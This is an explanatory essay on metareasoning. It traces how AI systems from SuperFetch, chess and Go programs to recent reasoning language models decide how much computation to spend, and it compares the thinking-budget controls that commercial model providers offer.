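Guardian's rule made it much faster and only occasionally led to a bad choice. But somebody had to choose the standard for "good enough" beforehand, just as they would a time limit or a fixed depth. The classifier came closer to estimating the value of a computation, although its designers had worked out in advance how useful each plan was.

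Twenty-seven years later, *Metareasoning Structures, Problems, and Modes for Multiagent Systems* (Langlois, Akoroda and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about twenty papers on metareasoning in groups of robots or programs. Most methods suited only one system, and few researchers had tested them against each other. Human developers had worked out the policies. Langlois and colleagues thought that tests on real vehicles were still needed to build confidence. In one project, the developers measured beforehand how well several methods of dividing up tasks worked with good and bad communication, so the robots only had to check the connection and pick the matching method.

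Surveys of published research can miss commercial software that used these ideas. One example is SuperFetch, a part of Microsoft's Windows Vista that loaded programs into memory before the user opened them. Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft developed its prediction method. InformationWeek's *Microsoft Predicts The Future With Vista's SuperFetch* reports that SuperFetch learned which programs a person used at different times of day and on different days of the week. It combined these predictions with a model of how much users mind waiting.

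Suppose there is room in memory for one more program. The user will open the email program next with probability 0.6, and having it ready would save 5 seconds. The user will open the photo editor next with probability 0.2, and having it ready would save 20 seconds. Loading the email program saves 3 seconds on average and loading the photo editor saves 4, so the computer should load the photo editor.

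SuperFetch therefore chose which work to do in advance, but it didn't decide how long to reason about a question. Horvitz described its predictions as accurate but gave no figure for the time it saved. A related feature would have predicted when users would be away from their computers and run virus scans then. It was left out of Vista because of timing.

### Does overhead explain it?

Budd and colleagues criticise the method in *Learning to select computations* for the time it spends calculating its estimates and for not scaling beyond small planning problems.

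The overhead of reasoning about a computation matters less when the computation is long. A chess program that examines a million positions a second spends a microsecond on each. If it also spent a microsecond estimating whether each position was worth examining, it would run at half speed. But if it spent a millisecond once a second deciding whether to continue, it would lose only a thousandth of its time. Overhead is therefore a good reason not to estimate the value of every small step, but not a good reason to skip deciding when to stop.

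Designers can also reduce the overhead by doing most of the work beforehand, as Budd and colleagues did when they trained a neural network on 10,000 practice problems.

### Were performance profiles the obstacle?

A controller that decides how long to run an algorithm needs the algorithm's performance profile. Grass and Zilberstein (1995), in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*, complained that existing systems used incompatible formats for these profiles and incompatible methods for connecting components. Developers therefore could not reuse algorithms from other projects and had to build each system from scratch.

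Their remedy was a set of programming tools. A programmer supplied one small step of an algorithm, a generator of realistic practice problems, and a function that scored the answers, and the tools measured the profile automatically. In one demonstration, the tools ran a sorting algorithm on 200 lists of 200 numbers and recorded how the share of neighbouring entries in the right order rose with time.

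The scoring function is easy to write for sorting but may be much harder to write for medical diagnosis. Grass and Zilberstein also warned that a complicated function might take too long to score intermediate answers while a system was running.

Missing profiles made control at run time harder, but they don't explain why designers preferred fixed schedules, because good fixed schedules need profiles too. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives the example of an automated repair system that diagnoses a fault and then plans a treatment. Suppose that x seconds of diagnosis have quality 1 − e^(−ax), that y seconds of treatment planning have quality 1 − e^(−by), and that the two qualities add up. With t seconds in total, the best time for diagnosis is the point at which another second would add equally to either part:

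x = (ln a − ln b + bt) / (a + b).

With a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and 20 seconds in total, the system should spend 9 seconds on diagnosis and 11 on treatment. A designer can work out the split in advance for every total time and store the results in a table. Zilberstein notes that such a schedule can be optimal in a completely predictable world.

Zilberstein proved that finding the best way to divide time among a program's many connected components is NP-complete, which may limit exact solutions to small programs. He also gave a fast method that finds the best division if each component's result feeds into at most one other component, better inputs never make a component's result worse, and each component has a limited number of inputs.

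### How good were the fixed rules?

In the repair example, the simple rule of dividing the 20 seconds equally between the two parts produces a total quality of 1.497, compared with 1.502 for the best division. With only 5 seconds, the best division is about 5 per cent better than an equal one. Few developers will work for months on a controller when a simple rule comes within a fraction of a per cent of the best schedule.

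Budd and colleagues found larger gains in two simulated tests. In one, a robot crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation both while planning and while moving. They compared their learned controller with rules that fixed the ratio of planning to acting, and scored each method by how much its total penalty exceeded that of the best plan if planning added no penalty.

The learned controller did significantly better than every fixed ratio. In the run described in detail, the robot planned briefly at the start and waited to plan at length until it reached a spot with little radiation. It then stopped to plan only once more in a journey of about 80 steps. No fixed ratio can produce this pattern. Lin and colleagues' controller, which looks only one planning step ahead, had 2.4 times the learned controller's excess cost because it couldn't take into account that planning would soon be safer.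 A learned controller that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times the excess cost of the unrestricted one and did not do significantly better than the best fixed ratio.

In the other test, a vehicle headed for the nearer of two finish lines without knowing whether an obstacle blocked it. The learned controller made a rough plan first and planned the longer route in detail only if it found the obstacle. The best fixed ratio had 51 per cent more excess cost than the learned controller.

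Small gains therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Budd and colleagues designed both tests to show the benefits of controlling when to plan, and their simulated agents had accurate models of their surroundings. The results show that large gains are possible, but they don't show that designers of ordinary systems were missing them.

### Faster hardware and harder testing

For much of this period, developers could also wait for faster computers. If processor speed doubles every two years, a controller that reduces computation by 40 per cent gives about the same speedup as waiting 18 months for a faster processor. The faster processor also speeds up every other program, and nobody has to write or test a controller.

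Many machines also had computing power to spare. Horvitz told InformationWeek that most processors are idle at any one time, and an extra computation on an idle processor delays nothing else. However, some developers still had to limit how much computing they used. Horvitz called the Vista developers "cheapskates" about memory and processor time. They doubted his predictions until his team tested them on records of how customers used their computers.

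Faster hardware is also a weak explanation where systems compete. If both sides in a chess match get faster computers, each still has a reason to use its time better than the other.

The evidence that testing was an obstacle is better for safety-critical systems. Garvey and Lesser report that the developers of ABE/RT fixed its allocations by hand because they assumed there would be too little time to solve the allocation problem in flight, and because they needed to show that an acceptable solution always existed. The developers planned for events arriving at the maximum rate. If up to five alerts could arrive in a second, each would get at most a fifth of a second, even though a single alert could usually have had the whole second. This wastes computing power, but engineers can check a finite list of allocations before the aircraft takes off.

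The CIRCA system shows how designers could allow some variation in computing time. One component repeats a fixed schedule of short tests and actions that keep the system safe, and reserves the longest time that each could need. Another component plans at its own pace and writes new schedules. Engineers can guarantee that the safety tests will run on time without predicting how long the planning will take, but they can't guarantee that the system will achieve its goals this way.

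### How chess programs manage their time

A chess program has to limit how long it searches, because a player who runs out of time usually loses. Developers used simple rules to do this. Early programs looked a fixed number of moves ahead. Later ones used iterative deepening, in which the program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, until its time for that turn runs out. It can always play the best move from its last complete search.

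Repeating the shallow searches adds little time. If searching one move deeper takes six times as long, all the shallower searches together take a fifth as long as the deepest.

The program also needs a time limit for each turn. With an hour left and about 40 turns to play, the limit might be 90 seconds. Many programs search longer if the best move has just changed and reply at once if there is only one legal move. They also look further ahead along forcing lines, such as a series of checks. Developers tune these rules by having different versions of the program play many games against each other.

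These rules capture part of the value of computation without calculating it. When there is only one legal move, searching can't change the choice, so it has no benefit. If the best move has just changed, it may well change again, so searching longer could help. A chess program therefore directs its own computation in the sense that it uses its results so far to choose what to compute next, but it doesn't estimate how much further search would improve its chance of winning.

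Speed also helped a lot in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. If each extra move of depth takes six times as long, a controller that halves a program's speed reduces its search depth by about 0.4 of a move. The controller would have to choose positions well enough to make up for that.

### Why UCT survived in Go

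Overhead is a much weaker explanation in Go. Simulating a whole game takes far longer than evaluating a short formula, so choosing which move to simulate next can add relatively little time. Go programs widely adopted UCT after MoGo's success, even though the bandit theory behind it assumes that every simulation earns a reward. Hay and colleagues' value-based rule fitted the problem better and beat UCT in their 2012 tests, but it did not replace UCT.

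One likely reason is that developers would have had to add the new rule to UCT, which still chose every move after the first, and tune the rule's stopping threshold. The rule also had a smaller advantage when programs ran many simulations, as strong programs do in serious games.

UCT programs could also avoid some wasted simulations more simply. They usually play the move they have simulated most often. If one move has received 600 of a planned 1,000 simulations, no other move can overtake it, and the program can stop without estimating the value of running more simulations.

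Better judgement of positions improved play much more than the value-based rule did. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and predicted the winner. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, whereas the value-based rule had won 64 per cent of its games in its best reported setting. The boards and opponents were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap may explain why developers worked on networks first. AlphaGo kept a bandit-style rule and added the network's suggestions to it. A network that can narrow 200 legal moves to five plausible ones leaves far fewer computations to choose between.

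The mismatch with bandit theory did matter later. In 2022, DeepMind researchers replaced the bandit rule that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used to choose the first move of each simulation. Their method was designed for making one good final choice. With 16 candidate moves and 64 simulations, for example, it simulates all 16 once, the best eight twice more, the best four another four times and the best two another eight times. It improved play significantly when the program could run only a few simulations, each of which required running a large neural network. With more simulations, it roughly matched the existing programs. The new method still needs the total number of simulations to be set in advance, and it doesn't compare the benefit of another simulation with the computing time it would take.

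### Two readings of the history

AI systems before language models may have rarely reasoned about their own computation because designers tuned them in advance to save computing. ABE/RT's allocations and the time rules of chess programs support this explanation. Another possible explanation is that estimating the value of computation had to wait for systems with demanding computations and widely varying problems. The DeepMind result fits this explanation, since a better selection rule helped most when the program could run only a few simulations.

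Deciding when to stop computing helps most when computing time is valuable and requests need different amounts of it. Suppose half of all requests need one second of computing and half need nine, a solved request is worth 1, and each second used subtracts c from that value. Always running for nine seconds is worth 1 − 9c. A controller that stops once the problem is solved takes five seconds on average, so it is worth 1 − 5c. It gains only 0.0004 if c is 0.0001, but 0.2 if c is 0.05. If every request needs exactly five seconds, a five-second timer does just as well, whatever c is.

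A table with two time limits is another alternative to the timer, and it is also worth 1 − 5c if the designer can tell hard requests from easy ones before the system starts. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to measure how much of the variation is predictable from the request and how much appears only during the computation. They could give the designers of a fixed table and of a controller the same practice problems and the same time for tuning, then vary the penalty for computing. If the table did as well as the controller even when the penalty was high, tuning in advance would be enough. If the controller outperformed the table as the penalty rose, that would suggest earlier systems had too little to gain.

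The obstacle test comes close to this experiment because the vehicle had to drive to the obstacle to find out whether it needed the longer route. A learned controller that did all its planning at the start had 30 per cent more excess cost than one that could replan on the way. But the comparison didn't vary the penalty for planning, and it used a problem designed to reward waiting for information.

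## Do language models spend their reasoning where it pays?

Language models that reason before they answer are expensive to run, and some questions need far more reasoning than others. The models write their reasoning one token at a time, and each token adds cost and delay. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with seven billion parameters wrote an average of 2,857 tokens per problem on one set of competition mathematics problems and 10,570 on a harder set. At $10 per million tokens and 50 tokens a second, a problem in the first set costs about three cents and takes about a minute, while one in the harder set costs about eleven cents and takes about three and a half minutes.

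Wen and colleagues describe two mistakes in how much a model reasons. Overthinking is continuing when the expected benefit no longer justifies the extra computation, and underthinking is stopping when it still would. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.00002, so 1,000 more tokens subtract 0.02. Writing those tokens is overthinking if they would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.81, but stopping is underthinking if they would raise it from 0.30 to 0.40. The length of the reasoning alone therefore doesn't show which mistake a model is making.

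### Rewarding useful reasoning

In 2024, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* carried Russell and Wefald's theory over to this problem. It scores a chain of reasoning z, written for a question x with correct answer y, as

R(z) = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z).

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y after writing the reasoning z, π(y | x) is the probability it gives without any reasoning, and l(z) is the number of tokens in the reasoning. The constant γ sets how much length counts against a gain in probability.

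Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, 0.8 after a chain of 100 tokens and 0.9 after a chain of 400. With γ at 0.1, the short chain scores 0.93 and the long one 0.90. With γ at 0.05, the long chain scores higher, at 1.20 compared with 1.16 for the short one.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) restates this reward with a penalty of γ times the length itself rather than its logarithm, so each token lowers the score by the same amount. The 2024 experiments tried both forms and used the logarithm because it made training more stable and gave better results. But the logarithmic penalty isn't proportional to the number of tokens used. Going from 50 tokens to 100 lowers the score by as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, although the second step adds a hundred times as many tokens.

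The benefit term also differs from the value of computation (VOC). It is the same whether the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1, but the second increase produces fifty times as many extra right answers. Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answer, so a training program can do it afterwards but the model can't do it while reasoning.

During training, the model writes four chains for each question, and the program discards those that lead to a wrong answer. If all four fail, it shows the model the answer and has it write a new chain that leads there. It then keeps the highest-scoring chain for each question, trains the original model to imitate these chains, and repeats the process with the improved model and more questions. The term π(y | x), which compares reasoning with answering immediately, is the same for every chain written for a question,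 so it doesn't affect which one the program keeps. As a result, a question that needs no reasoning still contributes its best chain to the training data.

The experiments used three models with up to eight billion parameters and four sets of questions, on school science, common sense, school mathematics and logical deduction. The method used 20 to 27 per cent fewer tokens than STaR, a similar training loop that selects chains only for correctness, and 36 to 37 per cent fewer than prompting the original models to reason. Average accuracy was slightly higher than STaR's for all three models, but the differences were within the margin of error.

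### Adapting to the question or to the subject

To check whether the models reason less about everything or mainly about easy questions, the test questions in the 2024 experiments were divided into 4,412 easy ones, which the smallest model, Phi-2, had answered correctly without reasoning, and 2,700 hard ones. For the Mistral model, STaR's chains averaged 149 tokens on hard questions and 98 on easy ones. The new method's chains averaged 125 and 32, so most of the saving came from easy questions.

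That is evidence of adaptation, but much of it could be to the subject rather than to the individual question. Without reasoning, Phi-2 answered 86 per cent of the science questions correctly and only 10 per cent of the mathematics questions, so the easy group is mostly science and common sense. The method shortened Phi-2's chains by 40 per cent in science and 34 per cent in common sense, but only 20 per cent in deduction and 8 per cent in mathematics. A designer could get a similar pattern by setting one fixed length for each subject.

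The experiments include no such fixed rule, but their results allow a rough comparison. In science and common sense, all three models did at least as well when they answered without reasoning as they did after the training. For Phi-2, a rule of using the original model to answer those two subjects directly and the trained model for the other two would get 66.9 per cent of answers right, with an average of 96 tokens of reasoning. The trained model alone got 64.7 per cent right with an average of 123 tokens. The comparison slightly favours the fixed rule, because the rule was chosen after the results were known and the original model needs worked examples in its prompt, which add input tokens.

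The trained models also showed this pattern on subjects outside the training data. On a broad test of school and university subjects, Phi-2 used 35 per cent fewer tokens for American history than when trained with STaR, and 37 per cent fewer for macroeconomics. Reasoning tended to lower its accuracy in both subjects. It used 20 per cent fewer tokens for chemistry and 12 per cent fewer for mathematics, where reasoning helped.

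### One budget for a whole exam

A model given only one question has no other use for its tokens. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions to test whether they can ration a token budget. The prompt listed every question with its point value and stated the total number of reasoning tokens allowed. The model could work in any order, skip questions and return to them. It wrote one continuous chain of reasoning, which the program cut off at the limit, and then gave its answers. Fan and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two larger ones, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

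They compared the number of tokens the models used on each question with the question's position in the exam, its difficulty and its points. The first three rows of the table give these correlations, averaged over the seven models, where 1 means the two quantities always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
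| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Score compared with an equal split, in percentage points | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran out of tokens before the end. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 per cent of the questions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in the 10-question exams and 4.7 in the 20-question exams.

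In the last row, Fan and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a fixed token budget among several questions. The model either got all the questions in one prompt and divided the tokens itself, or got each question separately with an equal share. When the models divided the tokens themselves, they did slightly better on average with five questions, but all seven did worse with twenty. Some of that loss may have come from the distraction of having many questions in one prompt, rather than from how the models divided the tokens.

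Following the printed order would do little harm if the early questions happened to be the best use of the tokens. To test this, Fan and colleagues had each model attempt each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They defined a question's value as its points divided by the tokens the model had used, or zero if the model had got it wrong. A question worth 10 points that takes 1,000 tokens therefore has a higher value than one worth 12 points that takes 6,000. In exams of ten questions with random point values, the questions that the models worked on overlapped with the highest-value questions by 59 per cent, exactly what a random choice would give. About 32 per cent of the tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong even with the larger token limit.

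The models may have been unable to tell in advance how long a question would take, but that can't explain why they made so little use of the points, which were printed beside each question. In one version of the exam, the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points. The two DeepSeek models still tended to start at the top, and they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

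Telling the models to plan how to use the budget helped them reach more of the exam. For the smaller models, the share of questions with substantial work rose from 40 to 54 per cent in the longest exams. But the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models were spreading their tokens more evenly without directing them to the more valuable questions. Results were similar in exams on predicting the output of short computer programs, where the order in which the models worked on the questions correlated almost perfectly with the printed order.

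### Learning to save tokens for later

Zhao and colleagues treat a token limit shared across questions as a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different values and weights to fill a bag of fixed capacity. Each question has several items, one for each amount of reasoning, and the model may take at most one. The weight is the number of tokens and the value is the expected score. In their version, the model must also answer the questions in order, and a question's true weight becomes clear only as the model works on it.

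Researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each answer by predicting its length: under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth label means that the model will skip the question. To produce the labels, the training program has the model attempt each question several times and records the lengths of the successful attempts. If every attempt fails, the program marks the question for skipping.

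In a second stage, the model practises on tests of three questions, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for the whole test. It earns a point for each right answer whose length it also predicted correctly. A skipped question earns nothing, so skipping helps only if the model can use the saved tokens on other questions. The model learns to divide the tokens among the questions, but people set the total. It mainly predicts how many tokens an answer will take, and forecasts the benefit of answering only when it decides whether to skip.

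The table shows the average score out of three on papers that put harder questions earlier.

| Limit for the paper | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 2,048 tokens | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 tokens | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.49 |

With 512 tokens, the small trained model also outscored DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and scored 0.49. But the bottom rows suggest that better rationing of tokens explains only part of the 0.78 improvement in the top row. A limit of 4,096 tokens allows more than 1,300 per question, and the original model scores no higher with it than with 2,048. With 4,096 tokens, the trained model still scores 0.49 more than the original, probably because training also made it better at solving the questions or presenting its answers. If so, about 0.3 of the 0.78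 comes from better use of scarce tokens.

Explicitly predicting lengths helped only when tokens were very scarce. Zhao and colleagues repeated both stages without the length labels, rewarding only correct answers. That version scored 1.19 with 1,024 tokens, slightly more than the full method, but only 0.68 with 512. It had apparently adapted to the 1,024-token limit used in training, while a model that predicts lengths can adjust better when the limit changes.

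With 512 tokens, the second stage raised the score from 0.81 after the first stage to 0.93. Replacing the second stage with a simple allocation rule outside the model raised the score to only 0.83. The main comparisons do not include an equal split of the tokens, so it is unclear how much better the trained model does than the best fixed allocation.

### Adding a controller outside the model

Training a model to manage its own reasoning also changes how it reasons, and the training has to be repeated for each new model. Wen and colleagues instead trained a separate controller with four billion parameters and left the reasoning model unchanged. The controller reads the reasoning as it appears, with no token limit set for the individual question. At the end of a paragraph, it can let the model continue or instruct it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude.

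In training, the model attempts each question several times under the controller's direction. A wrong answer earns −1. A right answer of length L earns

1 + 0.5 · (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min),

where L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same question. The shortest correct attempt therefore earns 1.5 and the longest earns 1.

By choosing these numbers, Wen and colleagues set how much accuracy the controller should give up for shorter chains. If it could cut correct chains from the longest length to the shortest, its average reward would rise even if the chance of a right answer fell by almost a fifth, say from 0.80 to 0.65. When they doubled the bonus for brevity, chains became shorter still, but accuracy on the easier mathematics set fell to 82.0 per cent, below the 85.2 per cent the model achieved without a controller.

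The exchange rate isn't a fixed penalty per token, however. A correct attempt that uses 1,000 tokens gets an extra 0.5 whether the other correct attempt uses 1,100 or 10,000. Wrong answers all get −1 whatever their length, so the controller gets no extra reward for stopping early on a question the model can't solve. Under the theory, stopping early on such a question is as valuable as stopping on one the model has already solved.

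The controller still roughly halved the length of the reasoning. The table gives averages over three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. The third mathematics set was different for the Qwen3 models.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | With the controller | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −46% |
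| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −54% |

The controller trained with only the first of these models, so it learned something about reasoning text that applies to other models too. The token counts exclude the tokens that the controller itself reads and writes, but Wen and colleagues report that total running time also fell substantially when both set-ups had the same amount of memory.

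Larger general-purpose models did worse than the small trained controller at choosing instructions for the 7B model. GPT-5.6 Luna cut tokens on the easier mathematics set by 54 per cent, but accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 per cent. The trained controller cut tokens by 42 per cent and raised accuracy to 88.0 per cent. Several of the large models hurried the reasoning on difficult problems. The small controller did the same before training, when it let the model continue on the hardest problems less than 1 per cent of the time. After training, it let the model continue 77 per cent of the time.

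One of the rival methods, ACTS, needs a token budget in advance. With the 7B model, it averaged 52.3 per cent accuracy and saved 22 per cent of the tokens. This result is for one budget rather than the best one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the controller's advantage a well-chosen budget would provide. The controller's results also depend on the reward. Of the five reward settings that Wen and colleagues report, only the one used for their main results improved accuracy on all five problem sets in that test.

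### Choosing the next piece of work

A controller that only shortens or extends a chain of reasoning can't do much about a bad start. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models which begin with a poor approach lose about 20 per cent in accuracy and seldom recover. Oh and Gobet propose having models assess a problem before starting on it, but have not tested this.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a system that can change its approach partway through a problem. Workers attempt the problem or check earlier attempts, and a controller decides what they do next. In each round, the controller first updates a short summary of what the work so far has established. It then lists possible next tasks without being told how much of the budget remains. Next, it judges which task is worth the computation given the remaining budget. Finally, it writes each worker's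 instructions and picks the earlier results that worker will see. For example, if a proof looks sound except for one unproved lemma, the controller can assign a worker to the lemma, start a new proof, or stop.

The third step comes closest to estimating VOC, since the controller compares a task's possible benefit with the remaining budget. But it makes this comparison in words, following a prompt that Dahal and colleagues wrote. They did not train the controller or have it calculate an expected improvement. They also set a fixed budget of model calls.

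The four-step system was compared with a simpler one that used the same workers but chose each action in a single step, with access to the full history of the work. The tests covered olympiad proofs, visual puzzles, long multi-step problems, and rebuilding a computer program from its documentation and behaviour. With the largest budgets, the four-step system scored higher on all four tests with all three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8). The average gain on the first three tests was between 3.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

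With smaller budgets, the four-step system's overhead could outweigh its benefit. On the program-rebuilding test with Opus 4.8, it scored 56.6 per cent with 400 calls, compared with 62.7 per cent for the simpler system. With 1,200 calls, it led by 67.2 per cent to 65.3 per cent.

On program rebuilding with GPT-5.5, both systems could make up to 1,200 calls. The simpler system stopped after about 18 per cent of them and scored 63.7 per cent. The four-step system used nearly all of them, at least 850 more than the simpler system, and scored 71.5 per cent. If a complete reconstruction is worth $100 and a partial one proportionally less, the extra 7.8 points are worth $7.80, so the extra calls are worth making only if each costs less than about a cent. The simpler system may therefore have been sensible to stop early, depending on the price of a call.

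A fairer test would hold the number of calls equal, for instance by having a fixed program run the simpler system five times and choose the best result. Dahal and colleagues did not test this, and they changed the controller's memory and summary along with the four steps, so the results can't show how much the judgement of value contributed.

The system did produce better judgements of finished work. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs, the workers' confidence in their own proofs was higher for a correct proof than for an incorrect one 55 per cent of the time, close to guessing, while the controller's verdicts rated the correct proof higher 88 per cent of the time. The gap was much smaller for the other two models.

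### Difficulty and the value of more reasoning

A model can give more tokens to harder questions without estimating what the tokens are worth. Suppose it has three questions to answer, and spending another 1,000 tokens on each would have these effects.

| Question | Chance of a right answer now | After 1,000 more tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
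| Very hard | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A system that allocates tokens by difficulty gives the most to the very hard question, while one that allocates them by VOC gives the most to the moderate question and, if using 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.05, stops on the other two. If a right answer to the easy question became ten times as valuable, the gain from those tokens would rise to 0.10 and they would be worth using, even though the question would be no harder. We can therefore tell the two systems apart by changing the stakes or the penalty for using tokens while keeping the questions the same.

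Most of the successes above haven't been tested this way. Wen and colleagues' controller lets the model continue 66 per cent of the time on the easiest level of the mathematics set and 77 per cent on the hardest, which fits either explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, every right answer is worth one point. The 2024 method saved least where reasoning helped most, as VOC predicts, but in its four main subjects, those were also the subjects where direct answers did worst.

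The best evidence that a system can estimate the value of computation is Ni and colleagues' stopping network, which used a model's internal states to predict the benefit of further reasoning. At least in mathematics, then, those states contain the information needed for the estimate. But a separate network had to extract it, and a separate rule had to account for the compute that further reasoning would use.

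The exam results are the strongest evidence that models don't make this estimate unaided. Fan and colleagues varied the stakes directly, and the models' effort hardly changed. Even after training, Ding and colleagues' coding agent didn't adjust to changes in its penalties unless the prompt also supplied probabilities. Most of the models in the two experiments were small, and Fan and colleagues did no training, so stronger or differently trained models might do better.

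The training methods give little reason to expect models to spend their reasoning where it is most useful, because they use a single fixed value of γ or a single bonus for brevity. If tokens become ten times as expensive, or an error ten times as harmful, the model will reason for just as long as before unless someone retrains it or gives it a new instruction.

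## Who sets the thinking budget in commercial reasoning models?

A developer who builds a route planner on a commercial language model sends each driver's request to the model's provider. The developer can include a setting that makes the model reason more or less; otherwise, the provider's default applies. How much reasoning the model then writes depends on both the setting and its training. The thinking budget therefore depends on the developer, the provider and the model, and the driver usually has no say in it.

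### The controls

OpenAI, Anthropic's *Effort*, xAI's *Reasoning* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe the controls that developers had in late 2026.

| Provider and date | Control | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 22 November | reasoning effort | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though many models support only some | medium on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
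| Anthropic, 23 November | effort | low, medium, high, xhigh and max | high on most models, medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| xAI, 23 November | reasoning effort | low, medium, high and xhigh on Grok 4.7 | high |
| Google, 24 September | thinking level | low, medium and high on Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium |

None of these levels stands for a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI and Google also say their models reason less about simple requests at every level.

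Developers can also set a hard limit on tokens, but it covers the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose a question takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 tokens of answer. With a limit of 3,000, the developer pays for all the reasoning and gets no answer. At a lower effort level, the model might reason for 1,500 tokens and answer within the same limit. Google recommends lowering the effort level for this reason, and says the limit doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking. So unlike a contract algorithm, the model doesn't plan its work to fit the limit. OpenAI advises developers who are new to its models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

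Anthropic also offers "task budgets", which give the model an advisory number of tokens to ration over the whole of a long task.

### Letting the model decide whether to reason

Claude models have an "adaptive" mode in which the model judges how complex each request is and decides whether to reason at all, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, this decision depends on the effort level. The model always reasons first at xhigh and max, and almost always at high. At medium it may skip reasoning for simple questions, and at low it skips reasoning for simple tasks where speed matters most.

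Developers can't turn off adaptive thinking on Claude Opus 5.5, though the model can skip reasoning on an easy question. On Haiku 5.5, developers can turn reasoning off at any level up to high.

Other providers have also stopped letting developers turn off reasoning on some models. Grok 4.3 had a "none" level, according to an earlier version of xAI's guide, but developers can't disable reasoning on Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra don't accept "none" either. Some Gemini models have a "minimal" level, which Google Cloud says is as close as possible to a zero budget.

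### From token budgets to named levels

Some older controls took a number. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.GenerationConfig.ThinkingConfig*, from the manual for a third-party programming library, describes the Gemini 2.5 control. Developers could enter 0 to turn reasoning off on some models, −1 to let the model decide, or a positive number to set a fixed token budget. Google has since replaced this control with thinking levels, and LangChain's *thinking_level* lists the old one as deprecated for Gemini 3 and later, meaning developers should stop using it. Anthropic likewise deprecated its numerical budget on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and recommended effort levels instead.

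A budget of 4,000 tokens is the same amount on any model that counts tokens the same way, but the meaning of "medium" depends on how the provider trained the model. Anthropic says that a given level produces different amounts of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and that Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. On one version of Grok 4.20, the setting determines whether 4 or 16 agents work on the request, not how long each one reasons.

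The British government's AI Security Institute has to translate between these scales in Inspect, its software for testing models. For example, Inspect sends both "xhigh" and "max" to Grok as "xhigh".

A developer can therefore ask for more or less reasoning, but has to run tests to find out how much the amount changes. Anthropic recommends that developers try each level on their own problems whenever the model changes, which amounts to measuring a performance profile with five points, one for each level.

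### Defaults and routing

If a request doesn't specify a thinking level, its level changes when the provider changes the default. All four providers have changed their defaults between models. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* gives medium as OpenAI's default for all reasoning models before GPT-5.1.

| Provider | Earlier default | Later default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none on GPT-5.1 | medium on GPT-5.5 |
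| Anthropic | high on Claude Opus 5 | medium on Claude Opus 5.5 |
| xAI | low on Grok 4.3 | high on Grok 4.5 |
| Google | high on Gemini 3 Flash | medium on Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Two of the changes raised the default and two lowered it, so they don't follow a single policy of saving computation or of selling more of it. A new model may also do as well at the medium setting as the old one did at high.

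The default effort level can differ between products that use the same model. Opus 4.7 defaulted to high for developers who called it directly, but Anthropic set the default to xhigh in Claude Code, its programming tool. The how-to site All Things How reported that this roughly doubled token use on long jobs. Opus 4.7 also divided text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, so the same work could use up to about 2.7 times as many. Anthropic raised subscribers' usage limits to compensate, and users could return to high with one command.

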